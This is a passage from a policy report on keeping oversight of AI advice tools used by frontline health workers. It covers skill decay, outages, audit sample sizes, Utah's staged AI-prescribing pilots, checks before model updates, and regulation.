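Knowledge lasted better than hand skills. In India and Kenya, 99% still passed the written test at the later check. But *Feasibility of engaging "Village Doctors"* reports that the share of trained village doctors in rural Bangladesh who knew how to treat a child's pneumonia at home fell from 74% in 2003 to 50% in 2007, while their knowledge of severe pneumonia held up. AI advice mostly replaces judgement, such as weighing a fever against a cough, which is neither a hand skill nor a fact. The resuscitation studies therefore give only a rough idea of how quickly judgement would fade.

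Practice restores much of the lost skill. In Nigeria, health workers whose scores were weak after six months did better after a refresher than they had straight after the first course (*Basic neonatal resuscitation*). It is less clear how often they need one. The Bihar study describes a randomised trial of CPR training in which monthly refreshers worked better than refreshers every 3, 6 or 12 months, which did equally well. This suggests that a yearly refresher may preserve as much skill as a quarterly one, but that neither would be enough.

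### No measurement in frontline workers

No published study appears to have measured whether frontline health workers lose skills when they use AI. Even for physicians, the evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, bases its account of skill loss on the Polish study alone. At Penda, the tool found fewer serious problems in officers' first drafts over the months, which suggests learning, but the officers wrote those drafts knowing the tool would check them.

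A proper test would compare workers who have used AI for a year with similar workers who have not, with the tool off for both groups. It should include both new recruits and experienced staff. A doctor would see the same patients, as in Kano, so that better notes are not mistaken for better care. The risk of losing skills probably differs between cadres. A Kenyan clinical officer has broad diagnostic skills to lose, while a lay worker in Lesotho has prescribed with an app from the start and has mostly learned to measure carefully and follow the screen.

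### When the power, the network or the money fails

Losing a skill matters mainly when the tool that replaced it is unavailable or wrong. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* mentions technical faults and lack of access as reasons AI may be unavailable. Both are more likely in a rural clinic than in a Polish hospital.

Suppose a worker makes the right decision in b per cent of visits before the tool arrives, in a per cent with the tool, and in d per cent without it once her skill has decayed. If the tool is missing for a share u of visits, her average is (1 − u) × a + u × d. This is better than her old figure of b as long as

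u < (a − b) / (a − d).

If performance is 60% before the tool, 70% with it, and 50% without it once skills have decayed, average care improves as long as the tool is down for less than half of all visits (10/20), so it could be down two days a week. For workers whose skills don't decay, no amount of downtime would make the average worse than before.

An average leaves out two problems, however. When a grant ends, workers lose the tool for every visit, and patients get worse care than before the programme began (50% instead of 60%) until the workers recover their skills. The Accra call centre described earlier similarly lost its expert advice when the clinics stopped paying. A programme may also have used the AI to justify cutting supervisors, who would take months to replace.

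Several safeguards can also fail together. A storm that knocks out a phone mast cuts off the chatbot, the advice line and the means of calling an ambulance, and it may also flood the road to the hospital. The worker then has only her own judgement to rely on. Software that runs on the phone itself, like the tool for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, would keep working through a network failure but would still need a charged battery.

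Many lay workers never had the skill the AI provides, so an outage only returns them to where they started, provided they also return to their old tasks. A worker who began treating rashes because the chatbot could name them should go back to referring those patients when it is down, and the programme needs to tell her so in advance.

### What helps, and what it costs a supervisor

The time estimates below use the earlier example of a supervisor with eight clinic workers. Her plan leaves about 12 minutes free each day, or 264 minutes in a month of 22 working days.

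| Countermeasure | Evidence that it protects skills | Supervisor time per month for eight workers |
|---|---|---|
| Worker writes a plan before seeing the advice | Indirect, from experiments on hints and guided tutoring | None beyond ordinary audit |
| Scheduled visits without AI | None so far, and the Polish result is discouraging | None, if she audits these visits in place of others |
| A 15-minute test every three months | Can reveal a loss, but may not prevent it | 40 minutes |
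| Short practice drills | Smaller losses in Tanzania, without random assignment | 30 minutes for one group session, or less if a colleague leads |

Drafting an answer before seeing the AI's takes almost no effort and, as noted earlier, preserves a record of the worker's own thinking. It may also keep her practising. The maths experiments suggest that people keep more skill when they work towards an answer than when they receive one, so a tool that prompts her with "Have you counted the breaths?" may be better than one that names the drug. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a related design by Buçinca and colleagues, in which explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with an alternative improved people's unaided performance more than ordinary explanations did. But nobody has shown that drafting protects clinical skill over months, and a worker in a hurry can write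 a careless draft and wait for the correction.

Several doctors recommend regular work with the AI off, including van de Sande and colleagues, who would also audit performance with and without AI separately. The idea is sensible but untested. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI, so they were in effect already following this advice, and their unaided detection still fell. If the fall was real, time without the tool is not enough, and people may also need feedback on what they missed.

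Working without AI also removes a useful check for some patients. A programme could avoid this by having the tool withhold its advice until the worker has committed to a final plan, then show any serious warning before the patient leaves. In the example, the supervisor already audits about 22 visits per worker per month. She could choose four of these from the visits where the tool did this and discuss what the worker missed, without spending extra time.

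Tests measure a group more accurately than an individual. If a worker who is right 60% of the time answers 20 test cases, chance alone will often move her score by 11 points either way, so a drop from 60% to 50% is weak evidence that her skills have declined. Across 50 workers, the average score on the same test is accurate to within about two points, if the workers are similar. Programmes should therefore use tests more to schedule refresher training than to judge individual workers, except when someone does very badly. In Tanzania, trainers coached the workers who scored too low until they could do the resuscitation correctly.

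Drills have the best evidence for preserving skills. In Tanzania's first eight regions, workers promised to practise, but follow-up visitors found many mannequins still in their packaging. In the next eight, each facility had a trained "champion", usually the head of the maternity service, who organised sessions of 10 to 15 minutes on whichever step a worker found hard. Scores fell by about 4 points in these regions, compared with about 10 in the first eight. Medical attendants, the least-trained staff, benefited most, with a drop of 1.7 points instead of 11.5. The regions and years differed, so the drills may not explain all of the improvement.

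Observational studies from Nepal had similar results, including one that found effective ventilation among workers who averaged eight drills in three months (*Effect of skill drills on neonatal ventilation performance in a simulated setting*). In a cluster-randomised trial in Uganda, workers who reviewed videos of their own practice kept their skills better over six months (*Adding video-debriefing to Helping-Babies-Breathe training enhanced retention of neonatal resuscitation knowledge*). Technology doesn't guarantee retention, though. In *eHBB*, a randomised trial of virtual-reality and video refreshers, resuscitation skills dropped within a month in every group and had only partly recovered by six months.

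Tests and group drills would take the supervisor about 70 minutes a month, which fits easily into her 264 minutes. Supervisors with 25 workers would have to rely on champions. Many programmes do much less. Only 20 of 48 Tanzanian health workers trained in childhood illness ever got a follow-up visit (*Factors influencing the implementation of integrated management of childhood illness (IMCI)*).

With so little time, a programme should choose which skills to protect. Practising doses from memory is probably a waste, because a worker who forgets a dose can look it up on a printed chart. The skills worth drilling are those that no chart or chatbot can supply and that a patient may need within minutes or hours: spotting chest indrawing, counting breaths, ventilating a newborn, and giving the first dose before a long journey. The worker needs most of these even when the AI is working, because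 the AI can't examine the child.

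## How can a programme tell that its oversight is failing?

Oversight can weaken unnoticed because a programme mostly hears about problems somebody has already spotted. To find the rest, it has to check finished cases that nobody escalated. A few dozen random records are usually enough to reveal a common error, but no affordable audit will reliably find a rare one.

### Why escalations are not enough

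Suppose two clinics each see 1,000 patients a month and each escalate 18 who are seriously ill. If the first clinic has 20 seriously ill patients and the second has 40, the first misses two and the second misses 22, but their escalation records look the same.

A fall in the number of calls is just as ambiguous, because the AI may have answered the easy questions or workers may have stopped doubting it. Asking workers to report the AI's errors doesn't solve the problem either. Workers in Kano rarely reported any, although many later said the AI had made some.

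A random audit can estimate what share of the patients who need escalation workers actually escalate. If a supervisor reads the records of a random sample of visits and finds ten patients who needed escalation, four of whom the worker had escalated, the share is about 40%. With only ten patients, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so a programme would need to combine results from several months or clinics before acting on the estimate. If the share falls over a year, workers are probably missing more of these patients.

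### What a random audit can find

Let p be the share of records that contain a particular error. One randomly chosen record is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n records are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that an audit turns up at least one error is therefore

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of records with the error | 20 records | 59 records | 300 records |
|---|---|---|---|
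| 10% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

In the earlier example, the supervisor audits about 22 visits per worker per month. If a worker gets the dose wrong in 5% of visits, the supervisor has a 68% chance of seeing it at least once that month. If the worker gets it wrong in 1% of visits, the chance is only 20%.

A programme can still be making errors when an audit finds none. The usual upper estimate is the error rate p that would leave a 5% chance of finding no errors in n records. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. After 59 clean records the rate is probably below 5%, and after 300 it is probably below 1%.

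All of this assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the records she reads. If she recognises half, she needs about 119 records rather than 59 to have a 95% chance of spotting an error that occurs in 5% of them. She may recognise fewer than half, given how little the doctors who rated Penda's notes agreed with each other. She also cannot see what the worker never wrote down. In Kano, the doctors who read notes reached different conclusions from those who examined the patients. So it seems worth spending some of the audit time on phoning patients or re-examining a few of them.

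The sample also has to be random. If workers choose the records, they will probably hand over their best ones.

### Passing or failing on 19 records

The arithmetic above suits dangerous mistakes, where even one is too many. Every worker makes some smaller mistakes, and a supervisor needs to know whether there are too many. *Lot quality assurance sampling* checks this with a small sample and a pass mark. *Tracking the Quality of Care for Sick Children*, which applied the method to health facilities in Jigawa, Nigeria, traces it to factory inspection in the 1920s. An inspector checked a few items from a batch, or "lot", and rejected the batch if too many were defective. In health programmes, the lot can be one worker's cases or all the cases in a supervisor's area.

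A common version uses 19 records, a target of 80% correct and a pass mark of 13 correct. *Independent evaluation of a canine Echinococcosis Control Programme in Hobukesar County*, about a dog parasite in China, describes a simple way to set the pass mark. The evaluator calculates how likely a worker performing at the target is to get each score or lower, and sets the pass mark at the lowest score for which that chance is above 10%. A worker who gets 80% of cases right has a 6.8% chance of scoring 12 or lower and a 16.3% chance of scoring 13 or lower, so the pass mark is 13.

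| Worker's true share of correct cases | Chance of passing (13 or more of 19) |
|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 50% | 8% |

The rule distinguishes a worker at 80% from one at 50% with less than a 10% risk of misjudging either. It is unreliable for workers in between, and one at 65% has about an even chance of passing.

It takes more records to distinguish levels of performance that are closer together. *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* describes a system to separate HIV clinics whose treatment cards matched the register at least 95% of the time from those where they matched 85% of the time or less. This took 76 cards per clinic, and seven or more mismatches would trigger an exhaustive review of the clinic's records. *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda*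 set its thresholds at 90% and 70% and sampled records separately for each village health worker. *Use of Lot quality assurance sampling surveys* (Mwanza, Zulu and colleagues, 2017) used the method in Zambia for a more basic check of whether community health workers had contacted the households in their quarterly surveys.

When a worker fails, the supervisor should read more of their cases rather than reprimand them. If a supervisor has eight workers who all get 80% of cases right, there is a 43% chance that at least one will fail in a given month. A worker at that level has only about a 1 in 200 chance of failing two months in a row, so a second consecutive fail is much stronger evidence of a real problem. A worker can pass with six errors in 19 cases, but if one of those errors is dangerous, such as sending a child home after a convulsion, the supervisor has to act whatever the score.

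The 19 records should also come from different days, because errors tend to cluster. If the scale was broken one morning, for example, 19 records from that morning would show little about the rest of the month. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* gives a model for calculating the sample size when errors cluster.

If the software stores the worker's first draft, the supervisor can score both the draft and the final plan from the same 19 records. If the final plans pass but the drafts fail, the worker depends on the tool and will struggle when it is down.

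### Extra audits for new workers and risky cases

Most randomly chosen visits are routine, so a supervisor with little time should also choose some on purpose. Good candidates are a new worker's first visits and any visit in which a small child had a fever, the worker left a red alert unresolved, or the worker changed the plan to match the AI's advice. Reading a new worker's first 59 visits, about three days of patients, takes about six hours at six minutes each. If none contains a dangerous error, the worker's rate of such errors is probably below 5%.

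Targeted audits find more errors, but they distort the estimate of the overall error rate unless the programme corrects for the targeting. Suppose the eight workers see 3,520 patients in a month, a tenth of them in risky visits, and the supervisor has time to audit 176 records.

| Type of visit | Visits in the month | Audited | Audited visits with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 352 | 88 | 11 (12.5%) |
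| Other | 3,168 | 88 | 2 (2.3%) |

Pooling the two rows gives an error rate of 13 in 176, or 7.4%. This is far too high, because risky visits make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all visits. Weighting each rate by its true share gives 0.1 × 12.5 + 0.9 × 2.3, or about 3.3%. A purely random sample of 176 would contain about six errors, so the mixed audit finds about twice as many and still gives a fair estimate.

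The random part is worth keeping because only it can catch an error when the worker was confident, the screen was green and nothing about the visit looked risky.

### Loosening the checks in stages

A programme can also use audit results to decide how much checking a tool still needs. Utah began testing this on 5 October 2026, when it let an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the AI chooses from a list of preapproved treatments.

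In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, a doctor approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions before it goes out. The AI then prescribes directly to about 500 more patients, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. They do this weekly according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's own post, they check 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

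The agreement threshold would usually stop a clearly bad tool. If doctors would agree with 90% of a tool's prescriptions in the long run, the tool has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100. At 93%, the chance is 29%.

The safety threshold is much weaker. If no serious events occur among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if none occur among 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Serious harm from a skin cream is probably far rarer than that, so the result would add little to what doctors already know about these drugs. For infants with fever, a rate of 0.6% would be unacceptable, and a programme that copied Utah's numbers could not rule out a rate that high.

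The last stage will also miss most uncommon errors. If the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month and a doctor reads 20, the doctor has about an 18% chance each month of seeing a mistake that occurs in 1% of prescriptions.

Doctors can agree with an AI when it is wrong, especially if they see its answer first. It also matters who the doctors are. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The company's own doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, and the state has since started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For a third pilot, by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce has stricter thresholds. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 renewal requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most nine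 disagreements in the second group.

In the acne pilot, the patient supplies the information, the AI decides and a doctor checks, with no frontline worker involved. The pilot therefore can't show whether looser checks would be safe where a worker examines the patient, writes the note and decides whether to follow the AI's advice. In a clinic, the programme would be testing the worker and the tool together, so a new worker should start at the first stage even if the tool has already passed it. The programme also needs a rule for going back a stage, such as two failed 19-record checks in a row.

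### Harms too rare for an audit

After the Penda trial's safety board first met, PATH, the trial's sponsor, hired two outside academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to work out how many patients it would take to detect a fall in serious adverse events. They calculated more than 100,000, over ten times the trial's size, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows why the number is so large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

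n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the event rates in the two groups. In the trial's control group, 0.37% of patients died or went to hospital. Detecting a fall of a quarter, to 0.27%, would take about 60,000 patients per group, or 120,000 in all. Detecting a fall of a half would take about 26,000. Both figures would be higher after allowing for the fact that each officer treats many patients. Agweyu and colleagues accordingly warn against reading the absence of a difference in their trial as evidence of equal safety.

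A large programme reaches these numbers quickly, since 200 workers who each see 20 patients a day treat 100,000 people in 25 working days. It is harder to learn what happened to those patients and to find a similar group treated without the tool. A ministry could compare the two groups by introducing the tool to districts in random order and counting deaths and admissions in hospital registers.

A programme can also review every death or emergency admission among recent patients. In the Penda trial, investigators had to report each one to the sponsor, the ethics committees and the safety board within 48 hours of learning of it. Such reviews can catch a case in which bad advice plainly contributed, but they can't detect a small rise in deaths that each look unavoidable.

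### When the model changes

A software update can change the advice in every clinic overnight, whereas a worker's skills fade over months. The Penda trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues say its results are specific to that version and to the kind of patients in the trial. They expect newer versions to do better, but a newer model can be better on average and worse at a particular task, such as reading local abbreviations, and audits of the older version won't reveal this.

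A programme can prepare for updates by keeping a set of, say, 300 past cases, many with danger signs, along with answers its doctors have agreed on. Before an update goes live, staff run the old and new versions on all 300. Doctors then need to read only the cases where the two versions differ, which may be a few dozen. This takes little enough work to repeat for every update and every change to the standing instructions, which set the thresholds for Penda's colours.

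Testing an updated model on saved cases will not catch every problem, because workers may respond differently to a tool that writes in a new style. It therefore makes sense to audit the first visits after a major update more closely, as with a new worker. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, so that the programme knows when to start these closer audits.

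### Using AI as the auditor

An AI system could read every record instead of one in twenty. Penda's model cost 4 cents per patient, and at that rate reading all 3,520 visits in the example would cost about $140 a month.

If 5% of the visits contained a serious error, and the AI flagged 70% of those and 5% of the rest, it would flag about 290 visits, 123 of them correctly. A supervisor who used her 176 record reviews to check 120 flagged visits and 56 unflagged ones would expect to find about 52 errors. If she chose the 176 records at random, she would expect to find about nine.

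The gain depends on the 70% figure, which may be optimistic, since Penda's tool often showed a green light for treatments that doctors judged wrong. The AI auditor also can't take account of a clinical sign that the worker never recorded. If it uses the same model as the tool that gave the advice, or a closely related one, it may well approve that tool's mistakes.

Reviewing 56 unflagged visits a month guards against this. Over three months, 168 reviews give a 94% chance of finding at least one error that the AI missed, if it performs as assumed. If the reviews find many more such errors than expected, the AI auditor is failing in a way the flags alone would not show. The supervisor should judge these records before learning whether the AI flagged them.

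### Who can switch the tool off

Finding a problem helps only if somebody has the authority to act on it. In the Penda trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and at other set times, and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. It could not order these steps, but a sponsor would find its recommendations hard to ignore.

Utah's renewal pilot shows that a programme can continue over the objections of medical experts when they can only advise. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and recommended immediate suspension. The state's AI policy office kept the pilot running. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the office has "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if the pilot misses its safety benchmarks, and invited the board to review the data. The office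 seems to have learned from this, since its director told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that board members had helped to develop the acne pilot.

There is a reasonable case for not letting any one critic stop a tool, since withdrawing a useful one also harms patients. But the official who promotes a programme is badly placed to judge when it has failed. Splitting the power to stop a tool may work better. For example, a district supervisor could pause it in her own clinics for a few days while a separate clinical board decides whether to withdraw it everywhere.

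After turning a tool off, a programme should check that workers no longer see its advice. During the Penda trial, a configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult, which affected 45 visits before staff corrected it.

### What regulators ask for

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. An ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission authorised the trial, but only as research. A clinic that simply buys a similar tool would not get that scrutiny, so its owner may have to decide what oversight is enough.

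The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much more specific. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk. The Act would probably treat a tool like AI Consult as high-risk if a company sold it in Europe, because the EU regulates most software that guides diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

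The World Health Organization's guidance is not binding, but it reaches the countries where most frontline workers are. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the WHO says people should stay in control of medical decisions and calls for human supervision both before and after an algorithm goes into use. In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include today's chatbots, it asks governments to require independent audits, after release, of models used on a large scale, and to publish the results by type of user. Neither the Act nor the WHO guidance specifies how many records to audit or how many workers each supervisor should have.

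Making suppliers liable for harm is another way to get results monitored. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla Health makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars it from limiting its liability for harm in its terms of service. This gives the company a reason to pay for good audits, whereas a supplier has much less reason to look for errors if the worker alone is accountable.

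Utah has also drafted a law for its 2027 legislative session that defines what counts as checking an AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. By that standard, a registered clinical officer who reads an alert and decides what to do could count as the reviewer. An ASHA has no licence, so a chatbot that advises her would have no reviewer unless a nurse read each answer before the ASHA acted on it. Any health ministry that writes similar rules will have to decide whether its lay workers count as a check on the AI or are among the people the check should protect.
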